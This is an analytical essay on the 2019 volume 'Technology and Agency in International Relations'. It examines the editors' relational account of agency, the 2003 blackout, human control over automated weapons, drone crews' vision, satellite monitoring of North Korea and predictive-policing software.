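# Technology and Agency in International Relations, edited by Marijn Hoijtink and Matthias Leese (2019)

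## The editors' argument about technology and agency

*Technology and Agency in International Relations* (2019) is a collection of essays on how technologies such as drones, databases and algorithms take part in world politics. Marijn Hoijtink, then an assistant professor at VU Amsterdam, and Matthias Leese, then a senior researcher at the Center for Security Studies of ETH Zurich, edited it for the Routledge series Emerging Technologies, Ethics and International Affairs. The book belongs to International Relations (IR), the study of politics between and beyond states, but borrows heavily from science and technology studies (STS), which studies how people make and use science and technology.

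The book has nine chapters in a little over 200 pages. It opens with the editors' introduction and a theoretical chapter by Katja Lindskov Jacobsen and Linda Monsees. Six case studies follow, on automated weapons, satellite images of North Korea, the US drone programme, blockchains in finance, predictive policing and the European Union's visa database. The last chapter is an interview with Claudia Aradau, professor of international politics at King's College London.

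Leese and Hoijtink begin their introduction, *How (not) to talk about technology* (2019), by arguing that people remain involved in technologies that seem to act without them. Autonomous weapons, software that searches data for terrorists and cameras that flag odd behaviour commonly cause worry because, if a machine picks the target, it is unclear who should answer for the choice. But a whole team on the ground operates and supervises a military drone, analysts feed and maintain counterterrorism software every day, and a security officer still has to check the camera's alert and act on it. So the editors prefer to speak of "socio-technical systems", people and machines that do a task together and that researchers study as one unit.

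Machines in such systems also do things their operators cannot. No human can recognise and engage an incoming missile within seconds, or find patterns in millions of database entries. Machines that can do so change what people are able to do and what they decide, and for Leese and Hoijtink this is enough to speak of agency. They quote a dictionary definition, "action or intervention producing a particular effect", which requires neither consciousness nor will. They concede that, under this definition, the claim that technologies are political agents may seem banal. But they think two old habits have kept IR from working with this claim, one in how scholars picture technology and the other in how they picture agency.

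### Technology as an outside variable

IR scholars mostly want to know why the international system changes or stays the same, and Leese and Hoijtink criticize them for treating technology as an outside force that politics reacts to once it has been invented. This approach, they argue, ignores how people came to build the technology and how it works in the offices and barracks where they use it.

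The editors' clearest case is realism, which holds that states compete for power because no authority stands above them. In 1949 the sociologist William Ogburn argued that steam power, which Britain acquired before other states, helped to make it the leading power of the nineteenth century and so eased the work of its diplomats. In his account, British steel mills then helped it to spread "European civilization" into Africa and southern and southeastern Asia. Ogburn treats steam as an input, as later realist work treats longer missile range or thicker armour. The more of it a state has, the stronger the state is, regardless of who developed the engines or how British politics shaped them. Barry Buzan, introducing the field of strategic studies in 1987, listed political structure and available technology as two separate variables.

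Liberal scholars see a world of growing interdependence in which companies, international organisations and other groups matter alongside states. James Rosenau called this "postinternational politics" in 1990. New technology, especially microelectronics, helps drive it, but Rosenau argued that none of these developments would have transformed world politics if adults everywhere had remained unskilled and detached from global affairs.

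Constructivists, who hold that people make the international world through norms and identities, give technology an even smaller role. Alexander Wendt argued in 1995 that material resources acquire meaning for human action only through the shared knowledge around them, so a missile means something different between allies than between enemies. On this view, the international system changes when norms change, and a new weapon alone does not change it.

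These schools do not support the editors' charge equally well. Ogburn's work fits it, but by Leese and Hoijtink's own account, Rosenau and Wendt hardly treat technology as an irresistible force, and realists accept that political structure influences which technologies states develop. The editors admit that their survey does not do justice to decades of debate. Their narrower complaint seems right. In all three schools technology matters through its consequences, and few scholars examine the technology itself. The editors describe a life cycle that runs from basic research through design, use and maintenance to replacement. Like Stefan Fritsch, they argue that IR has mainly studied the stage at which finished machines interact with politics.

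The editors call this habit determinism, using the word more broadly than most people do. Following Daniel McCarthy, they distinguish an instrumentalist form from an essentialist one. Instrumentalists see technology as a neutral tool that people fully control and that gets its meaning from use. Realist writing on armaments is the standard example. Essentialists see technology as a driving force with its own direction. Kenneth Dahlberg, for instance, wrote in 1973 of a "technological ethic" deep in Western politics, made up of scientific rationalisation, control of nature and the search for perfection. Lewis Mumford and Langdon Winner feared a similar force.

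The editors place instrumentalism under this heading, even though a tool that people fully control would not seem to determine anything, because both camps take the technology as given. Neither asks how existing social and economic arrangements went into it. The editors contrast this with Geoffrey Herrera's demand that technology be "endogenous to politics", meaning that scholars should treat it as both shaped from within by politics and affecting politics.

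In an endnote, the editors explain that by "politics" they mean the ways in which technology is embedded in politics, or has political effects through its interaction with humans, rather than debates about regulating or governing technology. So although they mention treaties banning weapons, they would look first at how a weapon's design already divides the decision to fire between a soldier and a computer.

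### From agents to relations

The second habit appears in IR's "agent-structure problem", which Wendt set out in 1987. The problem is whether people's actions explain international events, or whether the social structures around them determine in advance what they will do. Neorealists see structure as a constraint on states that already exist, while world-system theorists think it produces those states. Most participants in the debate have settled on some version of the view that agents and structures make each other. Leese and Hoijtink object that the participants consider only human beings and the structures they create, and never ask who or what can be an actor.

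Leese and Hoijtink look for a solution in the work of Patrick Jackson and Daniel Nexon, who proposed in 1999 that IR should begin with relations. Jackson and Nexon start with an action and ask how dealings with others produced an actor able to take it, whereas the usual view is that a state, leader or army already has the capacity to act before it does so. Leese and Hoijtink summarize the idea as "agency does not precede action, but action constitutes agency".

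The camera example from their opening pages illustrates the formula. Suppose software flags one person in a crowd, and a guard checks the image and stops that person. The guard would not have noticed the person without the software, which cannot stop anyone by itself. The ability to pick out and stop this person arose from the interaction between guard and software, and it would have been different if the guard routinely ignored alerts or the software flagged everyone.

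If that is right, research on agency has to be empirical, because nobody can know what form agency takes before looking at the interactions. Braun, Schindler and Wille (2018), in *Rethinking agency in International Relations*, likewise complain that IR scholars have tried to settle what agency is before engaging with any material. The same premise also implies that agency need not be confined to humans, but it does not show that machines contribute anything. Relationalism is also not a single doctrine. Jackson and Nexon, in a later article, *Reclaiming the social*, describe many varieties of it and a live disagreement over whether positions in a network or ongoing processes explain more.

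The editors' positive case draws on New Materialism, a family of theories that treat matter as active and deny that only humans act. Their example from these theories is a power cut.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit large parts of Ontario and the American Midwest and Northeast. It affected about 50 million people, and some parts of the United States had no power for four days. In *Vibrant Matter* (2010), the political theorist Jane Bennett built a theory of "distributive agency" around the event.

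In Bennett's account, several generators in Ohio and Michigan dropped off the grid for unrelated reasons, which changed how current flowed through the remaining lines. A brush fire burnt one line and others touched trees. Their load moved to neighbouring lines, which overloaded in turn. Power plants have equipment that disconnects them when conditions become dangerous, so each disconnection put more strain on the remaining plants. Within one minute, twenty generators along Lake Erie went offline. When the transmission lines along the lake's southern shore disconnected, the power they had been carrying reversed direction and ran in a counterclockwise loop from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario into Michigan.

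Bennett also looks for earlier causes, involving reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, voltage and current rise and fall in waves. When the waves are out of step, part of the power is reactive, meaning that it does no useful work such as turning a motor, but the grid needs it to keep its voltage up. Reactive power fades over distance, so plants have to generate it close to where customers need it, and heavily loaded lines consume more of it. Legislation in 1992 separated the production of electricity from its distribution, which encouraged long-distance trading and so loaded the lines. Generating companies had no financial reason to supply reactive power, because producing it reduced the power they could sell. None of the reform's advocates had foreseen the resulting shortage.

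The loop around Lake Erie is an example of agency without intention, because it made a difference to who lost power although nobody had intended it. Bennett does not deny that people have intentions, but she finds them "less definitive of outcomes" than other theorists do. She uses "actant" for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what happens, and insists that "an actant never really acts alone". In an interview on the website syntheticzero, *Agency, Nature and Emergent Properties* (2013), Bennett explains that agency in this sense is not the "strong kind of agency traditionally attributed to humans or God".

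Leese and Hoijtink go further than Bennett when they write that the chain of failures unfolded "almost without human interferences". This is wrong as a description of the whole event. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), concluded that the blackout was preventable. At 15:05, about an hour before the blackout, the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Then three high-voltage lines belonging to the Ohio utility FirstEnergy failed because the company had not kept trees clear of them. Its control room operators did not grasp how far the system had deteriorated, partly because the company had no procedure for making sure they knew whether their monitoring tools were working. The editors' phrase might fit only the short period from just before 16:06, when another major line tripped, to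 16:12, by which time the region had broken up into separate electrical islands.

The investigators also disagree with Bennett about reactive power. They accept that there was too little of it, but deny that the shortage was "a cause in itself", and blame corporate policies and poor voltage management. Some of this disagreement is about the meaning of "cause", and both accounts can be true. The Task Force tied causes to the bodies whose duty it was to anticipate trouble, so it was bound to identify organisations as causes. Bennett counted anything that had made a difference, including both electrons and members of Congress.

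Bennett and the Task Force differ over blame. Bennett thinks that blame "will not quite stick" to such a mixture of people and things, whereas the Task Force's report lists seven violations of the industry's reliability rules by FirstEnergy and two regional grid coordinators. The media scholar Sean Cubitt (2010) rejects Bennett's kind of reading in a blog post, arguing that the blackout arose from a conflict between supplying light and extracting profit and was not "an example of emergent properties in a chaotic network". Bennett does count profit motives, energy traders and deregulation among the actants, so the dispute with Cubitt is about how much weight they deserve. Evidence from the official investigation suggests that they deserve a good deal.

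None of this damages the editors' larger argument, and it may even help. A blackout that involved hardly any people would be a case of machinery running by itself, which the editors deny happens with drones and cameras. In the blackout that the Task Force reconstructed, overgrown trees, protective relays, poorly trained operators and vague industry standards formed a socio-technical system, and none of them alone would have cut power to 50 million people.

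### Five approaches and no general theory

The introduction takes its main example from New Materialism, but the contributors mostly use concepts from STS. The table lists the five most important approaches and where the editors place them.

| Approach | Main idea | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Social construction of technology (SCOT) | Disputes and choices shape a technology, which could have turned out otherwise. | Kaufmann on predictive policing; Glouftsios on the visa database; Campbell-Verduyn on blockchains |
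| Actor-network theory (ANT) | Networks of human and non-human actants produce events, whether or not any of them intends the result. | Olbrich on satellite images; Glouftsios; Kaufmann |
| Co-production | People make knowledge and technology together with social order, so neither comes first. The idea is Sheila Jasanoff's. | Jacobsen and Monsees; Campbell-Verduyn |
| Configuration | A design joins people, machines and ideas about them, and divides work between them. The term is Lucy Suchman's. | Leese on weapons systems |
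| New Materialism | Matter is active, and humans are not the only ones who act. | The introduction, through Bennett and others; the editors assign no case study to it |

Alex Edney-Browne's chapter on drones stands outside this scheme and uses theories of vision in IR together with critical military studies.

The approaches overlap, and their founders do not all agree. In the closing interview, *Technology, agency, critique* (2019), by Aradau, Hoijtink and Leese, Aradau points out that Jasanoff criticises ANT instead of building on it. The choice of approach affects what a researcher looks for. Someone who follows a technical controversy studies the dispute itself, whereas Jasanoff looks for the unspoken assumptions and national differences behind it. This leads back to hierarchy and social order, which IR scholars already care about.

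ANT also includes a rule of symmetry, which requires researchers to describe humans and non-humans in the same terms, without deciding beforehand which matters more. Leese and Hoijtink state the rule too strongly when they write that each element should count as "equally important to the network". Aradau reads symmetry as a precaution against taking inequalities for granted at the outset. On that reading, a study of a border database can start by treating servers and officials alike and still find that one ministry decided nearly everything.

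Leese and Hoijtink do not try to merge the approaches into a general theory, which they consider hardly possible and also undesirable. They reason that if agency arises in particular interactions, as the relational account holds, it will be planned in one place and accidental in another, and a theory that fixed its form beforehand would repeat the mistake they find in the agent-structure debate. They also oppose IR's preference for "parsimonious" theory, which explains as much as possible with as few factors as possible. When asked about the many competing terms, Aradau answers that having too few concepts would worry her more than having too many.

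She warns, however, that "relational" is a vague word and that researchers have to specify what each relation consists of. This matters because the book has no general theory, and so no general prediction to test. Its argument depends on whether the case studies show something about visas or drones that a scholar who treated the machine as a mere tool would have missed.

### Where agency sits

In the introduction, Leese and Hoijtink describe agency in two ways that conflict if taken literally, and they do not resolve the conflict. Early on, they call for research into the ways technologies "have, and exercise, agency". Soon afterwards they want to move away from agency as an attribute "located within someone or something" and to treat it as a product of interaction. But if agency arises only in interaction, a drone cannot have it by itself, and neither can its pilot.

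The editors' argument works only on the second reading. The first implies that machines act on their own, an idea the editors criticize in their opening pages. It would also undercut the book's stated aim of finding out how technologies alter and distribute agency and help to produce it. If the drone left the factory with a fixed amount of agency, there would be little to find out. The editors' looser wording, that a technology "has agency", works well enough as shorthand for saying that the system of people and machines it belongs to would act differently without it.

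Bennett only partly supports the editors on this point. She credits the assemblage, her word for a loose grouping of people and things, with an agency of its own, but she also gives each member "a certain vital force" and holds that non-human bodies have the power to make a difference. On her account, then, things already have some activity before they come together. Neither Jackson and Nexon's relationalism nor the editors' argument needs this claim.

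The relational reading attributes agency to a system of people and machines, but this does not show what the machine contributed or who should answer when the system kills the wrong person. Courts trace an act back to somebody's decision, and Leese and Hoijtink accept that this becomes harder once agency no longer depends on intention. The Task Force could assign responsibility for the blackout because it had a list of what each organisation was supposed to do, which the relational account does not supply.

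## Weapons, drones and satellite images

"Configuring warfare", Leese's chapter in the volume he edited with Hoijtink, deals with weapons that carry out part of an attack automatically. Leese asks which parts of an attack a design gives to the soldier and which to the computer, whereas people often argue about such weapons as if a machine were either autonomous or not. He uses Suchman's idea of configuration, which also covers people's ideas about machines, to examine engineers' scales of "levels of automation" and the recurring demand for "meaningful human control" in the debate on autonomous weapons.

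### Levels of automation

A reviewer of Hoijtink and Leese's book, writing for the website E-International Relations, illustrates Leese's argument with the example of a hostile tank. If a weapon's software classifies an object on its sensors as a hostile tank, what happens next depends on which of four designs the army has bought.

| Design | What follows | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
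| Advice | The system displays the tank and suggests a response. The operator decides whether to attack, and what. | No shot |
| Consent | The system selects the tank as its target. The operator has to approve the attack. | No shot |
| Veto | The system selects the tank and prepares to fire. The operator has a limited time to stop it. | The weapon fires |
| No human role | The system selects the tank and attacks. | The weapon fires |

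The sensor, the software and the gun could be identical in all four. If the operator is unsure or looking at another screen, the tank's crew survives under the consent design but dies under the veto design. Whoever chose between the two designs, perhaps years earlier, decided what would happen when an operator hesitated. A scholar who saw the weapon only as a tool in the operator's hands would miss this, so the example does what the editors want from a case study.

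Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons speak of "meaningful" control to exclude token supervision, as Suchman explains in *Il/legal War* (2025), a chapter of the collection *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*. Suchman quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who wrote in 2015 that operators should make informed and conscious decisions, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that an attack is lawful. They added that the weapon must be properly tested and its operators properly trained.

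This requires something different in each design. When the software gives advice, operators have to be able to look beyond its suggestions. When it needs their consent, they need time and some independent information, or they have no grounds for refusing. A veto is useful only if operators stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong. Where there is no operator, any control lies with the people who tested the weapon and the commander who chose when and where to switch it on.

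People disagree about how much of this is enough. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whose 2014 list Suchman reproduces, adds a level at which a person selects the target and starts the attack. Sharkey accepts that level as meaningful control, possibly accepts the advice design, and rejects the rest, including consent. The more familiar "loop" terms hide this disagreement. In Ingvild Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief for the Canadian think tank CIGI, humans "in the loop" have to authorise an attack, whether they consider one particular target or choose from a list. Humans "on the loop" may have only a veto, and when humans are "off the loop", the system attacks without them. So a government can truthfully promise a human in the loop and still buy the consent design, which Sharkey rejects.

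Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt Sharkey's list and propose "if-then" rules instead of one level of control for every weapon. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon will perform its tasks, and the "then" part states which level of control the law would require. A treaty could, for example, require only a human veto for a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles on the open sea, but require a person to select every target in a town.

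Leese and Hoijtink mention that the chapter also discusses the phrase "meaningful human control". Leese counts it among the cultural ideas that shape how people build weapons, because it presupposes a boundary between humans and computers. People who demand human control tend to picture a person deciding and a machine carrying out the decision. Under the consent design, though, the software finds the tank, labels it hostile and singles it out before the operator decides anything. Aradau and colleagues discuss the political value of working out what the human and the machine each do, which Aradau sees as a protection against dystopian talk of machines taking over.

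The weak point is the levels themselves. The reviewer writes that the choice of level makes a weapon more or less prone to fire, but that depends on what operators do. If they approve 99 of every 100 targets the software selects, a weapon that needs their consent will fire almost as often as one with no operator. A scale of levels contains no evidence from use, which is the only way to show how often operators refuse.

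### Control in name only

Bode's brief addresses this problem, mainly the risk that the human in the loop is "ornamental rather than meaningful", reassuring the public while having no real effect on the decision. One cause is automation bias. People tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgment, especially under stress and pressure. Another cause is lack of time. Operators of air defence systems may have only seconds to authorise a shot, too little for any real assessment of the target. Under these conditions, a consent design works much like the designs below it in the table.

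Military planners tend to be more optimistic. Bode quotes a British defence ministry paper according to which designers should assign humans and machines the tasks each does best. Critics of this method, supported by a long engineering literature, object that machines compensate for human weaknesses but also create new work that people are bad at, such as monitoring a process that rarely fails.

Bode's alternative is "distributed agency", which comes close to the relational view in the editors' introduction. Bode places practices on a spectrum by how much room they leave for people and for machines, and advises armed forces to map their own. More machine influence may be acceptable in processing data, for instance, than in proposing targets. The brief places five illustrative practices on the spectrum but doesn't say how to measure where a real one belongs, so two officers could map the same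 command post differently.

Despite this closeness, Bode needs a stricter idea of human agency than the editors do. Leese and Hoijtink's definition doesn't require intention, so an operator who approves every target without looking has agency, because nothing would fire without the approval. Bode objects that such an operator is not really choosing, so the brief ties human agency to making choices and using reason. The editors' definition is good for showing that software takes part in an attack, but it cannot explain what is wrong with approving targets without looking.

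States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, first in informal meetings and later in a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2026 the group's draft, known as the rolling text, contained specific measures for putting human judgment and control into practice. In *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)* (2026), a talk at a separate UN meeting in Geneva that June, Bode interpreted these measures as an attempt to prevent "nominal" control, in which people lack the time, information or mental capacity to do their job. The draft does not explicitly state this purpose.

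Such detail would improve on earlier texts. Bode's *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025) compares their wording. The expert group's earlier principles refer to the quality of "human-machine interaction". The Call to Action of the REAIM summits on military AI refers to "human oversight", and a US declaration refers to senior officials who oversee systems "effectively and appropriately". A weapon with a veto button might satisfy any of these texts.

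In Geneva, Bode also proposed that users be able to check a system's output against other intelligence and challenge it, and that they keep records and report problems to the system's developers. This could help an officer planning a strike for the next day, but it offers little to an air defence crew with seconds to act. For that crew, the decisive choices come earlier, when somebody sets the rules for what the system may treat as a threat.

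The level of human control can also change during a single mission. Bode cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) that attack without human approval in the final stage of flight. The introduction to *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* says weapons completely beyond human control are largely "a conceptual possibility". Both statements can be true, because soldiers still launch the drone and choose where to send it. So a rule requiring human control has to specify the stage at which it applies.

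Suchman doubts that the last row of the table could ever be lawful. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. As Suchman argued at a UN meeting in 2016, nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant. Tests can show that software follows its specification, but not that the specification suits the battle in which an army uses it. Even the tank is a difficult case, because its crew may be trying to surrender.

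AI has changed a great deal since 2016, and systems that learn from examples do not need a written definition. Suchman answers that they still depend on available datasets, while combat is open-ended. How well these systems cope with unfamiliar situations has to be tested by experiment, and the state of the field in 2016 cannot settle it. The legal half of the argument holds up better, because if the law leaves the definition of a civilian to judgment on the spot, it is hard to say what test score would count as passing.

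The rest of Suchman's chapter extends meaningful human control from weapons to the decision to go to war. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked a memo in which a US National Security Agency official asked for help monitoring the private communications of UN delegates. The aim was to win support for a resolution authorising the war. The invasion went ahead despite the leak and worldwide protests, and Suchman concludes that control has to include democratic control over starting wars. The point is fair, because soldiers can have full control of every weapon in an illegal war. However, a treaty on weapon design cannot prevent such a war, and requiring a parliamentary vote on every war will not give operators more time to look at a target.

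### What drone crews see

An armed drone with a remote crew seems to satisfy Sharkey's strictest level, since people watch the target and decide to fire. Edney-Browne's chapter, "Vision, visuality and agency in the US drone program", is about how this can still go wrong. Edney-Browne studies "visuality" in the practices of US drone crews, meaning the socially learned ways in which they see and interpret what is in front of them.

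Drone crews work long shifts and do several things at once while their eyes tire, and Aradau highlights the fatal consequences this can have for the people below. Crews also have to interpret what they see on the screen, and confirmation bias makes a crew that expects to find fighters more likely to take an ambiguous figure for one. The reviewer for E-International Relations adds that drone and satellite images can make users feel that they see and know everything, so they may mistake guesses for observations. Edney-Browne also objects to the growing authority of visual technologies in military affairs and to military institutions' exaggeration of what their equipment can do.

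Fatigue and bias would lead to different mistakes. A tired crew might fail to notice a child walking into the frame, whereas a biased one might mistake a farmer for a gunman. Shorter shifts should help with the first mistake but may do little about the second. Soldiers on foot patrol also suffer from fatigue and bias, so showing that the drone itself matters requires identifying something that the drone adds. The best candidate is the authority of the image. A commander who hears a soldier's report over the radio knows that it is one person's account, but live video seems to show events directly, even when somebody has had to tell the commander what the grey shapes are.

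Aradau brings up the chapter in a discussion of labour, which points to another complication. The air force decides how long shifts last and how many tasks each person has. If tired crews kill the wrong people, staffing is part of the explanation, just as neglected tree-cutting partly explains the 2003 blackout. This still fits the idea of a socio-technical system, but a study of vision alone would miss staffing changes, which are one of the easier remedies.

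Crews' own accounts cannot show how often they misread a scene, because they know the people on the ground only through the screen. Edney-Browne's separate doctoral thesis at the University of Melbourne, *The Drone Interface* (2020), examines the experiences of both US drone veterans and people who have lived under drone surveillance and bombardment in Afghanistan. *The Media and Drone Warfare* supports this choice of witnesses, arguing that outsiders who want to bear witness to a drone strike need human rights testimony as well as newer techniques. Its central case is the strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021.

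### North Korea from above

Olbrich's chapter examines how outsiders use satellite images to monitor human rights abuses in North Korea. Governments once did most such monitoring. The company Space Imaging launched the first fully commercial high-resolution satellite in 1999. Companies operated five such satellites in 2010 and nearly 50 by 2019, according to Jane's Intelligence Review's *Growth of commercial satellite imagery analysis raises ethical challenges* (2019). Olbrich's separate article, *Transparency from Space* (2019), describes the hopes of "global transparency" that came with commercial satellites, now that private groups could watch and publicise trouble spots anywhere.

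Olbrich uses actor-network theory, so he treats the satellite as a participant in shaping how others see North Korea. The country is secretive, and satellites strongly influence what outsiders can know about it. Analysts present their findings as evidence of abuses or threats, which confirms North Korea's image as a pariah state and gives other governments less reason to talk to it. Each round of monitoring also strengthens the satellites' reputation as an objective and neutral source of knowledge, and the images go largely unquestioned. The process could become circular, because if nobody talks to North Korea, outsiders can study it only from above.

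In another article, in *Space Policy*, Olbrich (2019) argues against the belief in neutrality on historical grounds. He examines what people expected of commercial imagery in the past and disputes the idea that it simply arrives and improves the world.

"Largely unquestioned" overstates how readily specialists accept satellite images. In 2016 CNN posted a satellite video of Pyongyang with commentary on the scarcity of cars and people. 38 North, a website of North Korea analysts, asked in *Satellite Imagery of Pyongyang* (2016) what CNN was talking about and suggested filing the item under "fake news". Three years later, 38 North's analysts wrote that the purpose of vehicles and equipment that had appeared near the uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon was "unclear", The World (2019) reported.

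Olbrich could reply that these analysts question particular readings but never doubt that satellites are the right way to study the country. That is partly right, since 38 North corrected CNN's interpretation but still interprets images itself. But his argument depends on policymakers seeing the images as neutral, which is harder when specialists publicly say that a picture is inconclusive. The CNN video suggests that the problem he describes is worse among broadcasters than among experts.

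Olbrich's claim about dialogue is also the hardest to prove. Donald Trump met Kim Jong-un in Hanoi in February 2019, when there were more commercial satellites than ever, so satellite surveillance evidently did not rule out talks at the highest level. After the summit failed, however, experts turned to satellite images for signs of what Kim would do next, which is the habit that worries Olbrich. Separating the effect of the images from that of North Korea's weapons programme and its secrecy would require tracing how a particular image changed a particular government's decision.

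The reviewer for E-International Relations concludes from the chapters on drones and satellites that the people and states in these images have no chance to offer a valid account of their own. The North Korean government is partly responsible for its own situation, since it could answer a mistaken reading by letting outsiders visit the site, an option its citizens do not have. *Watching North Korea from the Sky* describes a project in South Korea that combines satellite images with witness testimony to locate places where the state killed and buried people. The article acknowledges that images can be misread and that such errors can have serious consequences. It also recommends using the images in interviews to help witnesses give information that satellites cannot record.

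## Predictive policing, border databases and blockchains

Predictive policing uses software to estimate where crimes are likely to happen, or who is likely to commit them, so that officers can act beforehand. In *Who connects the dots?*, the seventh chapter of Hoijtink and Leese's volume, Kaufmann (2019) asks who or what finds the patterns behind these estimates. People who fear predictive policing and people who sell it often talk as if the software found the patterns by itself.

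Kaufmann studied seven prediction programs and interviewed 11 people, including software developers, programmers and police staff, whom she identifies only by letters. She did not observe police officers at work, which would have meant travelling to three continents and at least five countries. Her evidence is therefore good on how people build such programs but thinner on how officers use them on patrol. She presents her results as the life story of an algorithm, from the plans before its birth to its possible death.

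### Purpose and data

One developer told Kaufmann that clients decide what a program should forecast before the developers even look at the data. This choice determines what the police get, such as a map of streets if they want to prevent burglaries or a list of names if they want to rank known offenders.

Developers of predictive policing software need records of past crimes, but they disagree about how much data to use. Some want to be "greedy" and connect every database they can find. One thought that sales of headache medicine might be relevant, though he accepted that data protection was probably a good reason not to record them. Others use only the type, place and time of each crime, because anything more makes the software harder to manage.

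At this stage, police officers and the forms they fill in have the most influence. An officer may learn a lot from chatting to a woman on her front steps, but none of it reaches the program unless the officer files a formal report. Even simple entries involve judgment. One interviewee wondered whether police have a scene under control when they handcuff the suspect or when they have given first aid to someone with a gunshot wound. Data on prison inmates likewise reflect what police, magistrates and guards decided earlier.

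Developers also clean the data by deleting what they consider errors, sorting entries into categories and sometimes removing whole variables. One of them said that cleaning data to make a program fairer makes it less accurate and leaves everybody "equally worse off", and that policymakers had to decide whether the added fairness justified this. Kaufmann doubts that we can tell so clearly when a dataset stands for accuracy or justice. She has a point, because the developers measure accuracy against police records. If those records exaggerate crime in one district, a program that matches them less closely may be closer to the truth.

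### Twenty officers in a hundred

A police officer estimated that about 20% of the police enter 80% of the information in the database. At that ratio, in a force of 100 officers with 1,000 entries, 20 officers would make 800 entries, or 40 each, and the other 80 would make 200, or 2.5 each. An officer in the first group would contribute 16 times as many entries as one in the second.

This would do little harm if the busy recorders were spread evenly across the city. But suppose the city has two districts with equal crime and 50 officers each, and 14 of the 20 busy recorders work in the north.

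| District | Busy recorders | Other officers | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 14 × 40 = 560 | 36 × 2.5 = 90 | 650 |
| South | 6 × 40 = 240 | 44 × 2.5 = 110 | 350 |

A model trained on these entries will predict almost twice as much crime in the north as in the south, although the difference reflects where officers write things down. Testing is unlikely to reveal the mistake, since developers check the predictions against entries from the same database, which are skewed in the same way. If the force then sends extra patrols north and they file extra reports, the gap will grow. The officer who gave the estimate also told Kaufmann that it is hard to understand how arrests will affect the algorithm's formula later.

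The exact figure deserves little weight, because it is one officer's impression and "80/20" is a popular rule of thumb. The effect also depends on the type of crime. Victims often report burglaries, whereas police records of drug dealing depend much more on where officers look and what they bother to enter.

### Training and testing

In Kaufmann's account, criminologists supply the model's basic assumptions about crime, programmers turn them into code, and police officers "rubber stamp" the result. The program then predicts crimes that the programmers know about but have withheld from it. When its predictions are wrong, it changes its parameters and repeats the test, millions of times, keeping the settings that worked better than others. Once the results are good enough, the developers use the program on one computer and continue training it on another.

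Here the machine does the most, because after the setup it tests new parameters without help and can find things nobody told it to look for. One program linked crime to the phases of the moon. The interviewee knew of no literature on this and guessed that people might see more outside on bright nights, but stressed that the result did not mean that the moon explained the crime. Even so, people had chosen the data and the underlying theories, and had decided what level of performance was good enough.

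Another program, which maps criminal networks, can link a person to a group even if no database lists them as convicted or suspicious. The officer who described it said that when police do something to a citizen, "it's based on a higher level of knowledge". Kaufmann objects that people who talk this way rarely consider how many human decisions went into that knowledge. Her objection is especially serious here because someone without a record has little chance of finding out which entry created the link, let alone correcting it.

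When officers tried the program, many complained, according to one developer, that it marked the wrong spot and that they knew better where the next crime would be. Some developers thought that the officers' informal knowledge could improve the software. Another replied that officers are biased and that algorithms, even if they are biased too, at least decide faster. This is a poor answer because deciding faster does not reduce bias.

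The interviewees also disagreed about whether a program should show the reasons for its predictions. One saw no need for them as long as the result was good. Two others wanted them because an officer who knows why a flat is at risk can give its owner better advice after a burglary. Reasons would also make predictions easier to dispute, and one of the two pointed out that hidden parameters make the program less transparent than an officer's own strategy.

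### On patrol

Kaufmann asked one interviewee whether people would be out of the loop in making predictions. The interviewee replied, "Well, someone needs to push that 'On' button". Most of the developers expect officers to do more than this and say the software leaves judgment to them, but the developers cannot make sure officers exercise that judgment. One admitted not knowing whether some force simply floods every marked area with patrols, which would amount to "policing the poor minority communities" and was not the software's purpose.

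Small design choices matter here too. One interviewee argued against updating predictions in real time, because officers would look at their phones instead of the street. Another suggested that officers and software check each other. If one rates a risk as low and the other rates it as high, the officer should repeat the assessment. This is sensible, but it only works if officers form their own view before they see the software's rating. Otherwise automation bias, which also affects weapons operators, could lead them to copy it.

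Kaufmann originally wanted to focus on the agency of algorithms "and on that alone", but found that she could not understand it without considering the data, the history of technology in police work and, above all, the people. Through the project, she came to appreciate human agency in relation to the agency of objects. This fits the editors' view that agency arises in interaction, and it is a useful correction to research that treats the machine as the exciting new actor.

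It is also less surprising than it sounds. Kaufmann's evidence came largely from interviews, and people describing their work tend to focus on what people do. Developers have a reason to say that officers make the decisions, because officers then share the blame for mistakes. But that motive hardly explains why a police officer would volunteer that a fifth of the force fills most of the database.

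The life-story metaphor works less well. Kaufmann describes algorithms as "eager learners" who quarrel with their teachers and eventually graduate. This makes the program the main character, although the story's main lesson is how much depends on everyone else. She concedes that her study cannot show whether algorithms have awareness or intentions, and her findings would be just as strong without the metaphor.

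### Whether algorithms die

The metaphor leads to a mistake at the end. Kaufmann says an algorithm dies when it stops computing. She writes that whether it will stop "is not computable" and, citing an interviewee, that one has to run the algorithm to find out.

This misstates the halting problem, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. No single method can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. But we can easily prove that many particular programs will stop without running them, such as one that reads 1,000 crime reports once, counts the burglaries and prints the total. Running a program does not settle the general question, because one that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

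Kaufmann's other point about death is better, and it does not depend on computability. An algorithm can influence police work after the police have replaced it. If it sent patrols to the north of the imaginary city for five years, their reports are still in the database, and the next program will train on them.

### Watching the software in use

In *Criminal Futures*, Egbert and Leese (2021) supply much of the observation that Kaufmann's study lacked. Between 2016 and 2019, they worked with 11 police departments, seven in Germany and four in Switzerland. They conducted 62 interviews, wrote 40 field protocols, collected 378 documents and shadowed crime analysts using the software.

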